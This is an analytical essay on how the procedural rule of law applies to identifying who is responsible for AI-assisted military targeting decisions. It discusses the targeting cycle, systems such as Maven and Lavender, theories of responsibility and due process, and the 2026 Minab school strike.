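# Procedural rule of law and the identification of responsible actors in AI-involved military decisions

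## How people and software come to share a military decision

The procedural rule of law concerns how officials exercise power and how others review what they did, rather than what the rules contain. It calls for assigned authority, stated reasons, evidence, impartial inquiry and a hearing. These demands are unusually hard to meet in war. An attack that kills civilians may be a lawful accident, a breach of the state's obligations or a crime, and nobody can tell which without establishing who decided what, on what information and under what authority. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on the conduct of war that includes the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols, places duties on those who plan and order attacks as well as those who carry them out.

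Armed forces now share much of that planning with software that uses artificial intelligence (AI). Most of this software consists of decision-support systems, which find, rank or describe possible targets or courses of action. People then decide, and the software does not fire weapons itself. The best-known example is the US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites Pentagon officials' figures of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The officials also reported 13,000 targets struck in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, an average of about 340 a day. An inquiry into any one of those strikes would have to reconstruct work that began well before the launch and passed through many offices.

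### One strike, from data to damage report

Officers call this chain the targeting cycle. It runs from collecting data through nominating, checking and approving a target to the strike and its assessment. Two public texts, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) and NATO's *AJP-3.9*, divide the cycle into six phases, which staff may repeat or run in parallel. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) adds the experience of more than fifty practitioners. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reported, based on internal documents seen by Bloomberg, that the Pentagon approved a new version of *JP 3-60* in April 2026 that gives AI a larger role in designating targets.

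Suppose an air force strikes a warehouse that its files describe as a store for missile parts. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, had settled much about the building before any analyst noticed it. In the first phase, the commander issues guidance on priorities, the criteria for identifying targets, what forces may do to them, and which subordinates may validate targets or approve lists. In a NATO campaign, the alliance's council has by then issued broad categories of approved targets. If missile production is one of them, staff further down decide only whether the warehouse belongs to it.

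Collection managers then direct satellites, drones and listening equipment at the area, and analysts turn what these collect into intelligence. The Pentagon first used AI in targeting on a large scale at this stage, through Project Maven, which began in 2017. At that time, by Ekelhof's account, one drone's video feed occupied at least three technicians, analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on tasks such as counting objects and typing into spreadsheets, and the force could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the data. Software that recognises trucks and crates eases the shortage of analysts' time, but it also determines which images reach a person and how they are labelled. An analyst who receives a clip marked "weapon" forms a different first impression than one who receives the same clip unmarked, and footage that the software does not select may reach nobody.

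The analysts' conclusions go into an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages in a central database that holds the intelligence, planning and legal information on one entity. From then on, most people work from the folder, not the building. Studying an adversary's air defences or oil industry as a system takes months, and Ekelhof notes that this work should preferably start in peacetime, so a force may enter a war with folders that are years old. Staff also have to maintain a separate no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools, but a check against it catches only what someone has entered. If an aid organisation rented the warehouse two years ago and no analyst recorded the change, the folder still describes a missile store and the no-strike check finds nothing. According to a preliminary military assessment summarised in Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the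 War on Iran*, US maps had a comparable flaw in the case of the school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit on 28 February 2026. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, drew attention to a bold-type warning in the Pentagon's manual on target development that careless work at this stage can, in extreme cases, damage the strategic position of the United States and its allies.

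A target is nominated twice. An analyst, or now a program, first nominates an entity for development, and it joins a list of candidates once its file meets set standards. After validation, one of the force's components (air, land, sea or special operations) nominates it for attack within a given period. Between the two nominations, the commander may ask the intelligence agencies to vet the candidate, which means checking whether it really serves the function described in the file. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made vetting optional because the agencies could not handle every target, and intended it for cases with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible dual use. They added that the agencies' answers do not change the commander's authority and do not "reduce or share in the risk of a strike". The decision therefore stays with the commander even when only people in another organisation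 could spot the mistake. Ekelhof, writing about NATO practice, considers it important to vet every target before it is nominated for attack.

In validation, a board compares the candidate target with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own instructions on when and how it may use force. Legal review takes place throughout this stage and again at the targeting board, where a legal adviser, the chief targeteer and the director of operations brief the commander, who makes the decision. The lawyer reviews a description of the target, so the legal reasoning can be sound even if the description is wrong. For example, a lawyer may correctly conclude that a missile store is a military objective when the warehouse described as one actually holds flour. *Bad, Mad, and Cooked* (Devitt, 2024) considers a language model that retrieves rules and precedents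 for such a review, with an expert checking its answers. Such a tool could improve the legal reasoning without adding evidence about what the warehouse holds.

Specialists next match a weapon to the target. For years, programs have calculated how many weapons of which type will do the desired damage, based on the target's size, shape and hardness and the height and angle of delivery. Another program estimates collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects. The commander uses that estimate to judge proportionality, the IHL rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that no casualty figure alone may determine whether to strike. But the estimate affects who decides, because a target whose expected collateral damage exceeds the regional command's criteria goes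 up to the secretary of defense or the president. An outdated belief about who uses the warehouse can therefore make the estimate too low and leave the decision at a lower level of command.

The commander accepts, amends or rejects a draft list of prioritised targets, which may contain more targets than the force has the weapons or aircraft to attack. By then, staff have condensed the folder on each target into a brief. Orders then go to a unit, whose planners repeat the earlier steps in finer detail. The unit must positively identify the target and watch for changes, but for a planned target these last checks confirm decisions already taken, and a crew that launches a long-range missile at a set of coordinates has little to check them against. When a target appears only in the field, a single aircraft may find, identify and strike it with a much shorter approval process.

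After an attack, analysts assess the result. They can usually see whether the weapon hit its aimpoint, but as Ekelhof points out, it is harder to tell from the air whether the attack was lawful, and that may take an inspection on the ground. Their findings are used in the next round of guidance and target lists. If the report records that a missile store was destroyed, it appears to confirm an error made two years earlier.

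### Where Maven, Gospel and Lavender fit

Maven began by sorting drone video and now covers most of the targeting cycle. According to Klare, it combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, lists targets by type, ranks them, proposes a unit and munitions for each strike, and afterwards reviews damage reports and produces new lists within minutes. Since late 2024 it has done part of this with Anthropic's language model, Claude. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited other suppliers, including OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran with precise locations.

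Maven is now in use in every US regional command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Work used to pass between offices as folders, lists, briefs and orders, and each handover gave somebody a chance to object. Using a single screen saves time partly by reducing the number of handovers. The next step may be faster still. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on a tool built from software agents, which are programs that carry out chains of tasks with little supervision.

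Public knowledge of Israel's systems rests mainly on press reports. Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2023 and 2024 and relying largely on unnamed intelligence officers, described two systems used to nominate targets. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures for attack. Lavender scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Israeli military disputes this description of Lavender. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says its analysts examine each target independently.

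### Software that advises and weapons that fire by themselves

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, gave Schogol, a reporter at Task & Purpose, the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its AI-enabled sensor detects movement. The Pentagon's definition, which Heller (2023) quotes, also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so long as they can engage targets without further input. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that definitions this broad include anti-radiation missiles and the close-in missile defences that navies have carried for decades. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a continuing lack of agreement on what the term means.

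Despite that dispute, an investigator examining the use of an autonomous weapon knows to start with the person who activated it, at a certain place and time, with some expectation of what it would attack. That human decision comes just before the machine takes over the last part of the cycle. With a decision-support system, the investigator should look beyond the officer who approved the strike, because that officer chose from options that others had assembled, relied on descriptions that others had written, and never saw the alternatives the software had removed.

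Commanders relied on other people's files long before machine learning. By one estimate that Ekelhof cites, intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. But a commander could ask the analyst who wrote a file why she believed it, and a score on a screen has no author to question. A badly chosen software setting also spoils every file processed with it, whereas an analyst with poor judgement spoils only her own. A faster pace makes both problems worse. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, roughly one every ninety seconds, although staff may have prepared many of them in advance.

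CNA (2018), a US research organisation that analyses military operations, concluded from recent battlefield experience that human control over the trigger pull alone would not adequately protect civilians. Regulation has mostly covered that final stage. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy applies to weapon systems and, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise judgement. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill proposed extending the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* said this would be a "big change".

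### People outside the command post

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars and the AI Now Institute, shows how much a military decision can depend on a cut-off chosen by someone who is absent when the decision is made. An army scores residents of a town from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to belong to the enemy, and the software classes everyone at seven or above as a member. A man called Christo scores seven. The analyst on shift has three minutes, cannot read the dialect of Christo's messages, skips some of the evidence and confirms the score. If the cut-off had been eight, the software would have classed Christo as a civilian.

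The people who select and label training data have a similar influence. One of Abraham's sources said that the team behind Lavender had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil-defence workers in the training data. A less obvious version of the problem can arise without any engineer intending harm. According to Devitt, if engineers spend most of their effort on categories of military target and little on protected objects, the finished system will be poor at recognising what it should spare.

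Developers sometimes work alongside the people who use their tools. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps as a model because its operators and software engineers develop such tools together. This probably produces better tools, but it also means that an engineer may adjust a function while a commander is relying on it during an operation. Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, expects armed forces to add AI to existing systems more often than they field it alone. A fault may then lie in the new model, the old database or the connection between them, each of which has its own maintainers.

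Allied staff also contribute to these decisions. NATO members can feed their national target analyses into a common database, though Ekelhof found that they often do so with strict limitations. An officer from one state may therefore approve a strike based on another state's file without seeing all the information behind it. The allies also do not share one definition of a target. In a formal reservation to NATO doctrine, the United States objects that the alliance's definition is too broad for American use and reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations.

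### Many hands, responsibility gaps and distributed agency

In a 1980 article on public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what that person could know and control, and blaming the organisation as a whole, because that lets every member escape responsibility. He proposed asking what each contributor did to bring about the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

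A responsibility gap, by contrast, exists when harm occurs and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn from experience create such gaps, because their makers and operators can no longer predict what the machines will do, and it is unjust to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control. Robert Sparrow extended this argument to weapons in 2007. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, found good reasons not to hold any of them responsible for a war crime by a truly autonomous weapon, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

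Sparrow's argument depends on a machine that chooses for itself, and no machine chose the warehouse. Decision-support systems seem to produce too many candidates for responsibility, not too few. But a responsibility gap could still arise if the analyst had no instruction to revisit old folders, the engineers' threshold passed its tests, and the lawyer and commander relied on the file as their procedures allowed. Each would have met the standard for the job, and the aid workers would still be dead. Whether criminal law leaves a gap in such a case depends on its own tests of knowledge and intent. The organisational gap comes from how the institution divided the work, which it could have done differently.

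Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, doubts that human and machine contributions can be separated so neatly. Bode uses the term "distributed agency" to mean that the capacity to choose and act arises from the interaction of people and machines and does not belong wholly to either. The balance varies along a spectrum. Software that only collects and displays data tends to leave people more room to decide than software that predicts behaviour or recommends an action. Time pressure shifts the balance towards the machine, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. Distributed agency explains well why an officer may approve a strike freely and still decide very little. It is less useful for identifying who is responsible, because a court cannot try an interaction. But Bode's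 account still leads back to people, because the machine's share in the outcome reflects earlier choices by designers, programmers and data labellers.

### Four questions that "who is responsible?" runs together

Devitt works from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI (2023), which distinguishes causal, moral, legal and role responsibility, as well as the trustworthiness of a person or organisation. For a military strike, the useful distinctions can be put as four questions, each of which has a different answer in the warehouse case.

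The analyst who left the folder unrevised partly caused the strike. So did the software that matched aid lorries to a pattern of missile deliveries, the engineer who set its sensitivity, the commander and the crew. No law can hold some of these causes, such as the software, answerable.

Only the commander who approved the target list, or the subordinate to whom the commander had delegated that power in the first phase, had authority. The engineer had none, however much the engineer's setting influenced the result.

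Devitt's conditions for blame are that a person knew the situation, could have intervened and acted freely. Someone with wrong information is not to blame unless their own conduct kept the right information from them, but recklessness and negligence count as fault even if nobody meant harm. By this standard, the commander may be blameless and the analyst at fault, or the reverse, depending on what each knew about the age of the file.

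Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. The duty applies even without proof of blame. The commander may owe an explanation for an approval given in good faith, and the state may owe one for its forces whichever individual erred. Devitt expects accountability to go wrong in practice, with society likely to punish the operators nearest the strike while those who create, deploy and maintain the decision systems face little accountability.

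## What the rule of law demands as procedure

The duty to explain a decision to a body that can judge it comes from the rule of law, an ideal that philosophers and governments define in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, revised June 2026) describes its basic demand that people in authority act within a framework of public norms instead of following their own preferences, and that they answer through law when there is reason to think they exceeded their authority. Theories differ over what else the rule of law requires, and some of the proposed additions suit courts far better than military command.

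### Rules, rights and hearings

Formal accounts concern the shape of legal rules. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that rules should be general, public, prospective, intelligible, consistent, stable and possible to obey. His eighth principle, congruence, requires officials to act in line with the declared rules. Fuller gave these principles moral weight because judging people by secret or retroactive rules treats them as if they could not govern their own conduct.

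In 1977, the philosopher Joseph Raz accepted most of this but compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which helps a surgeon and a murderer equally. His own list included independent courts, open and fair hearings and easy access to judges. He defended these largely as ways to help the law guide people, since nobody can rely on a law when making plans if judges misapply it.

Substantive accounts add requirements about what the law contains, usually respect for human rights. The British judge Tom Bingham argued that a state which savagely persecutes part of its population does not observe the rule of law, even if its statutes carefully regulate the victims' transport to camps. Raz thought such additions would turn the rule of law into a complete social philosophy and leave it without a distinct meaning. This disagreement matters less for the narrower task of finding out who made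 a military decision, because both sides want fair procedure. But Bingham's example shows that procedure has a limit, since a force could commit an atrocity and still document it perfectly and name everyone who ordered it.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), complained that academic lists of the rule of law's requirements omit what most people want when they call for it. Protesters in Pakistan wanted the government to stop dismissing judges. Detainees at Guantánamo Bay wanted to see the evidence against them and answer it. Fuller called his principles "procedural", but Waldron reads him as meaning only that they were not substantive, and Fuller said little about courtrooms when he set them out.

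Waldron therefore proposed a second list, adapted from one by the American judge A. Wallace Tashima. It applies whenever a government wants to impose a "penalty, stigma, or serious loss" on someone. That person is entitled to a hearing before an impartial tribunal, which must act on the evidence and argument presented to it. A legally trained officer who is independent of the rest of the government must preside. She may have a lawyer and time to prepare, attend every critical stage, and confront the witnesses against her. She is also entitled to an assurance that officials gathered the evidence under proper supervision. She may present her own evidence and argue about what the evidence and the law mean. The tribunal must give reasons that respond to what it heard, and she must have some right to appeal to a higher tribunal.

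The list rests on an idea about respect. Waldron argues that officials may deal with a rabid dog or a derelict house without a hearing, but a person has a view of her own conduct and can explain it. He therefore objects to definitions of a court that mention only its output, such as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's description of courts as bodies that determine with authority whether someone has broken a rule. A secret session held without the accused would fit that description. A targeting board would nearly fit it too. It applies legal criteria to a particular building or person, with a lawyer present, but nobody in the room speaks for the people inside the building.

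Waldron admits that the argument hearings allow makes law less predictable, and predictability is the main thing that formal theorists value. This is a particular problem where the law uses standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", instead of rules, such as a numerical limit. According to *Thinking About the Rule of Law*, a Law & Liberty review of Waldron's later collected essays, he holds that the modern rule of law depends on standards as much as on rules. IHL certainly does, since its central tests are whether a precaution was "feasible" and whether civilian harm was "excessive". A commander cannot look up the answers, so someone has to exercise judgement at the time, and that person is the one who can defend it later.

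Governments have mostly adopted definitions that combine all three accounts. The United Nations' standard definition comes from Secretary-General Kofi Annan's 2004 report to the Security Council on justice in societies during and after conflict. Annan described a principle of governance under which all persons, institutions and entities, public and private, including the state itself, are accountable to laws. Those laws must be public, equally enforced, independently adjudicated and consistent with international human rights norms. This definition matters for military software because Annan wrote it for countries in or just emerging from war, and because it covers private entities, which would include a company that supplies a targeting system.

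The Venice Commission's *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) is more detailed. The commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, adopted it in December 2025 to update a 2016 version, partly because technology had begun to affect basic premises of the rule of law, including the accountability of individual human decision-makers. For any administrative decision based on an AI system, the commission now asks whether the authority can explain why the system chose a particular solution, who is responsible if it goes wrong, and which aspects of the decision people left to the system and which they kept. It also asks older questions, such as whether the law clearly defines each authority's powers and whether courts can overturn a decision made without hearing the other side. The commission intends the checklist as a guide to assessing a country as a whole, not as a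 set of rules binding in all circumstances, and it mainly had civilian administration in mind.

### What carries over to war

The commission says little about war. It says the rule of law must prevail even in a public emergency and counts the right to life among the rights that no emergency can suspend. A footnote makes an exception for "lawful acts of war", but to apply it, somebody still has to establish whether a given attack was lawful.

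The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of fitting emergencies into the rule of law. A state may keep its ordinary safeguards in force, rely on flexibility, or write special rules in advance. IHL resembles the last of these because states agreed in peacetime on what their forces may do in wartime, which makes the rules predictable. The danger of this approach, according to the entry, is that a diluted version of the rule of law may come to displace the ordinary one.

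Fuller's principles apply unevenly in war. The Geneva Conventions are general and public, but rules of engagement and targeting criteria are often secret. In the Airwars scenario, no resident could have learned that a score of seven would make him a target. The Stanford entry points out that laws address officials as well as the public, and a secret rule can still direct officials. The analyst can follow the cut-off of seven, and an inquiry can later check whether the analyst did. Congruence therefore remains a workable demand even when publicity is not, as long as someone can find out what the officials did.

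Waldron's list, by comparison, seems impossible to meet. An air force cannot give the people in a building notice of a proposed strike and a chance to object, because they would leave or move the missiles. Many targets also appear and vanish within minutes, too quickly for a hearing.

Apart from the problem of surprise, a hearing might have nothing to decide. Gabriella Blum and Philip Heymann explain in *Law and Policy of Targeted Killing* (2010) that in law enforcement the state punishes people for individual guilt, must prove that guilt in court, and may kill without trial only in narrow cases such as self-defence against an immediate threat. In war, by contrast, a soldier who has done nothing wrong may lawfully be killed in his sleep because he belongs to the opposing force. An article in Small Wars Journal on the killing of Osama bin Laden lists killing an enemy combatant alongside court-ordered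 execution and self-defence as exceptions to the ban on taking life. It concludes that the raid was lawful whether or not bin Laden had offered any provocation.

IHL also has its own substitute for a hearing, the duty to take precautions in attack. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify targets and to spare civilians. The attacker performs this duty alone and meets it by taking enough care, without having to give anyone a chance to reply. Fuller warned lawyers against their inclination to "judicialize" every function of government. He was writing about economic management, but adjudication seems even less suited to a campaign with hundreds of strikes a day.

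This objection succeeds against any proposal for hearings before attacks on enemy forces. Waldron's essay does not answer it or discuss battlefield targeting.

### Where the objection stops

The objection assumes that the file is correct about the target. The occupants of a missile store would have little to contribute to a hearing, but if aid workers have rented the building for two years, they know the one fact that would have prevented the strike. Hearings are a way to respect people and also to learn what officials do not know, so a force that skips them, even for good reasons, loses that information.

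In another essay, *Targeted Killing or Death Squads*, Waldron doubts that any neutral principle, meaning one that would hold for every state alike, can justify states in killing identified civilians whom they consider a serious threat. He observes that many countries use death squads without calling the practice "targeted killing". In his view, any norm that permits such killing relaxes the norm against murder and is therefore particularly open to abuse. A defender of such strikes would reply that members of an armed group are not civilians. But whether a given man is a member is often in doubt, and systems such as Lavender, according to press accounts, exist to estimate the answer. Acting on such an estimate means deciding a question about one person on the evidence, as a court does, but without letting that person respond. Waldron's argument makes the lack of a hearing harder to ignore,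 especially when a military selects people one by one, though it does not establish that a hearing must come first.

Part of the missing procedure can take place before the attack. The Venice Commission discusses a comparable problem with police and national-security databases. People cannot protect their own interests because they cannot inspect those files, so the commission's answer is an independent supervisory body with the powers and resources to protect those interests for them. The nearest equivalent in targeting would be an official outside the team that nominated the target, whose job is to look for evidence that the target is civilian. The optional vetting by US intelligence agencies comes close to this.

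More of the procedure can take place after the strike, when surprise no longer matters and there is usually time. Survivors, relatives of the dead and the organisation that rented the warehouse can then be heard. An officer accused of an unlawful strike also has a claim to be heard, because Waldron wrote his list for people who face a penalty, stigma or serious loss at the hands of government. The conditions of war are no reason to deny her a lawyer, the evidence or an impartial tribunal. Waldron's requirements therefore apply most fully to the people who decided on the attack, and only in a weaker form to those it killed, who suffered their loss without any process. A hearing after the strike also depends on evidence that the attacking force holds and may wish to keep secret.

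Governments sometimes argue that the rule of law protects them too, so vague rules should not bind them. Waldron (2009), in *Are Sovereigns Entitled to the Benefit of the International Rule of Law?*, questioned whether states can claim this protection as individuals do. The reasons given in the Stanford entry are that states negotiate the treaties that bind them and know their obligations far better than a private person knows the criminal code, and that a presumption in favour of a state's freedom can come at the expense of the people international law protects. Uncertainty about how an old rule applies to a new targeting program is a poor reason to excuse the state from explaining its decision.

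The international lawyer Dustin Lewis asks, without drawing a comparison with courtrooms, what has to be in place before anyone can apply international law to a use of AI in armed conflict. He considers three groups of people. The first is those who act for the state, including engineers, operators, commanders and legal advisers. They need to understand well enough how the tool performs in the circumstances where it is used, work out which law applies, judge before the operation whether the use would be lawful, and impose whatever limits the law requires. Afterwards they need to establish who did what, assess whether the state broke the law, and see that consequences follow if it did.

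The second group consists of outsiders, such as other governments' lawyers or the judges of an international court. They can act only on conduct that they can detect and attribute to a state. Lewis warns of a "double black box", in which armed forces keep secret the workings of technology that is already hard to understand. The third group applies criminal law to individuals at the International Criminal Court and needs conduct that it can trace to a natural person and test against the elements of a crime.

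This argument avoids the objection about hearings because it starts from duties that IHL already imposes. A state that accepts a duty to verify targets cannot coherently run its operations so that nobody could tell whether it had verified them. Lewis's account, however, rests on the premise that existing law allows only human beings to apply it, which Lewis presents as arguable, not settled. The phrase "sufficiently understand" also sets no threshold. Pilots fly aircraft whose engines they could not build, and no commander will follow the internal workings of a language model. A reasonable minimum would be knowing what the software's output is evidence of, how old the underlying data are, and under what conditions the output tends to be wrong.

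### Technological due process and procedural regularity

Civilian agencies faced a version of this problem before armed forces did. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron examined software that cut off welfare benefits or put travellers on no-fly lists. Administrative law separates making a general rule, which involves public consultation, from deciding an individual case, which involves a hearing. Citron argued that software merges the two. A programmer who translates a regulation into code inevitably alters it, and the software then applies the altered rule to thousands of cases although no official adopted it. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

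Citron's remedies, which she called technological due process, included an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each automated decision, testing of the code, and training for officials on their tendency to trust computers. Hearing officers who relied on a program's output would have to explain in detail why they did so. An engineer who sets how closely lorry movements must match a pattern of missile deliveries is in the position of the Colorado programmers, because that setting is a general rule about which buildings become candidates. The comparison fails in one important respect, because Citron's scheme depends on complaints to reveal errors, and those come from people who know they have lost benefits and can appeal.

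In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues studied a narrower property, which they called procedural regularity. A decision is procedurally regular if the authority fixed the rule before it knew the case, applied the same rule to everyone and did not adjust the rule to get a particular result. They argued that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove that a decision meets these conditions. A reader may be unable to predict what the published code will do, and cannot tell whether it is the code that ran.

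They proposed cryptographic tools instead. An agency first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the program. The commitment reveals nothing about the program, but the agency cannot later substitute another program without detection. A zero-knowledge proof then lets the agency show that a particular result came from the committed program and the committed data, without disclosing either.

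This would appeal to an armed force because it could show an investigator that the software version and threshold in use on the night were the ones its commander had approved, without revealing anything to the enemy. The force would also have to commit to each update, which is awkward when engineers adjust functions during an operation. Regularity guarantees only consistency, so software that treats every stale folder as current would still be regular. A commitment also does not identify the person who chose the rule, unless the force records that too.

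### Five demands

These sources support five demands that an armed force must meet if anyone is to identify afterwards who made a decision: authority assigned in advance, a decision-maker who can give reasons, a record made at the time, an inquiry independent of the people it examines, and a hearing that can end in a finding and a remedy. No single source sets out all five, and some have stronger support than others.

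There is a strong case for assigning authority in advance, because an institution that works out who was in charge only after a disaster can choose whoever is most convenient. The Venice Commission wants the law to define officials' powers and the limits of their discretion, and it wants clear lines of responsibility where AI is involved. Lewis's sequence also depends on someone having the task of judging legality before the operation.

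Requiring reasons from a commander takes a longer argument, because it goes beyond both Waldron, who requires them from tribunals, and the Venice Commission, which extends the duty, in principle, to administrative decisions. The Commission also notes that even a court need answer only the arguments that were decisive for the outcome. Lewis provides the basis for extending the duty to commanders, since a person who does not understand a tool cannot judge whether using it is lawful, and Citron provides the model of an official who must justify relying on a machine. A commander who says only "The system rated it 0.9" has described what prompted the approval. To give a reason, the commander would have to explain why that rating, given the age of the imagery and everything else in the folder, was good enough to treat the building as a missile store.

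Citron's audit trail and Lewis's requirement that outsiders be able to detect what happened and who did it directly support keeping records. Waldron's list does not mention records, but the right to confront evidence is worth little without them. It matters that people make the record at the time of the decision, because officers who know how a strike turned out will remember their doubts differently, and an updated program may give the same building a different score.

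The sources largely agree that review should be independent. Waldron asks for an impartial tribunal led by an officer who is independent of other government agencies, Annan for independent adjudication, and the Venice Commission for judicial or other independent review of any discretionary power. Lewis gives a role to both the state's own personnel and outsiders, so an internal inquiry can be a useful start, but it cannot be the whole process, because the commander who delegated a power has an interest in finding that the subordinate misused it.

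Waldron, who concentrates on the hearing, says least about the remedy that should follow it. Support for a remedy comes from the Venice Commission, which requires that those responsible for public decisions be legally accountable, and from Lewis, who lists the possible consequences. A state may have to stop the conduct, guarantee that it will not happen again and make full reparation, while a convicted individual faces a penalty. An inquiry that can only recommend more training does not meet the demand for a remedy, even if its findings are honest.

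The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that checklists drawn from rule-based government are an inadequate basis for assessing how algorithms affect the rule of law, because they assume that a human official makes the decisions. That is a fair criticism of a checklist meant to tell good technology from bad. The five demands have a narrower purpose and would apply equally to a strike that officers planned without AI. AI makes them easier to miss, for instance when nobody had clear authority to set a threshold that shaped a thousand nominations.

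### Blaming the system, or blaming one person

After a bad strike, an institution may report that "the system" or "the process" failed. *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles* (Kgomosotho, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, warns against vocabulary that leads to such reports. It cautions that terms such as "AI decision-making" may not match established standards in IHL and human rights law, and it warns against stretching "commander" and "command responsibility" beyond their meaning in international criminal law. It compares this use of language to that of the drone campaigns after 2001, when states introduced phrases such as "signature strikes" to make new practices appear to fit existing rules.

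Of the five demands, a finding that the software made the decision fails every one that concerns a decider. Nobody can delegate legal authority to a program as a commander delegates it to a deputy. A program can produce text that looks like an explanation, but it is not accountable for the choice, and it has no interests that a hearing could protect or a penalty could harm. Waldron's reason for hearings, that people are capable of explaining themselves, does not apply to a program.

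"The process failed" is a harder case because it is often true, as it was of the warehouse. But an inquiry that stops there treats the process as something no one designed or could have changed. To be adequate, the inquiry must also establish who designed the process, who had the power to change it, what that person knew about its weaknesses, and what the institution must now do for the people it harmed.

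Naming someone as responsible is worthless unless that person held the authority, had access to the information that mattered and got a proper hearing. Naming a scapegoat identifies a person but does not meet this standard. Devitt expects blame will usually fall on the operators nearest the strike, who are also junior enough to punish without embarrassment. Dicey, the Victorian constitutional lawyer whom Waldron quotes, wrote that a judge's first duty is to punish crime without doing injustice.

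There is also a practical reason to insist on the hearing: the accused has a stronger motive than anyone else to trace the decision back through the chain, demand the folder's history and call the engineer who set the threshold. If she accepts a quiet reprimand instead, nobody has to explain either, and the same threshold may still be in use the next day.

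## The Minab school strike: who decided what

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. An uncorrected file like the one in the warehouse example appears to have led to the strike. The Pentagon still had not published its investigation by late September. Outsiders know about the decision from anonymous officials, satellite images, and a United Nations inquiry that had no access to Iran and got no answer from Washington. These sources are largely consistent about the building and the missile, but much less so about who knew what and whether software contributed.

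### The morning in Minab

The strike happened on a Saturday in Ramadan, an ordinary school day. In July the news agency AP reconstructed the events from video, satellite imagery and interviews. It found that bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 a.m. Teachers in Minab phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. At 10.15 Iran's state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father came for his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was coming. The man left with his son for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

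The missiles hit between 10.30 and 11.30, according to the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of three independent experts. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026) quotes the mission's report. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base. It found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. AP could not verify how many munitions hit the school itself.

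Identifying the state was comparatively easy. An Iranian news agency released video of a missile diving almost vertically into the compound, and weapons specialists recognised it as a Tomahawk. The New York Times (2026) pointed out that only the United States uses Tomahawks in this war. President Trump nevertheless told reporters on 7 March that Iran had done it, and two days later said he did not know enough about it. The missile's designation, RGM/UGM-109, covers both ship- and submarine-launched versions, so it does not show which crew fired.

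### Counting the dead

Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out, and families feared retribution if they talked. A Minab resident told AP that by evening, doctors at the local hospital estimated they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably an undercount. State media reported about 150 dead the next day and 168 soon afterwards.

News organisations differ over what the figure of 168 includes. AP gives it as the total and says most were children. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) cited Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults. Reports from March, including The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), gave at least 175.

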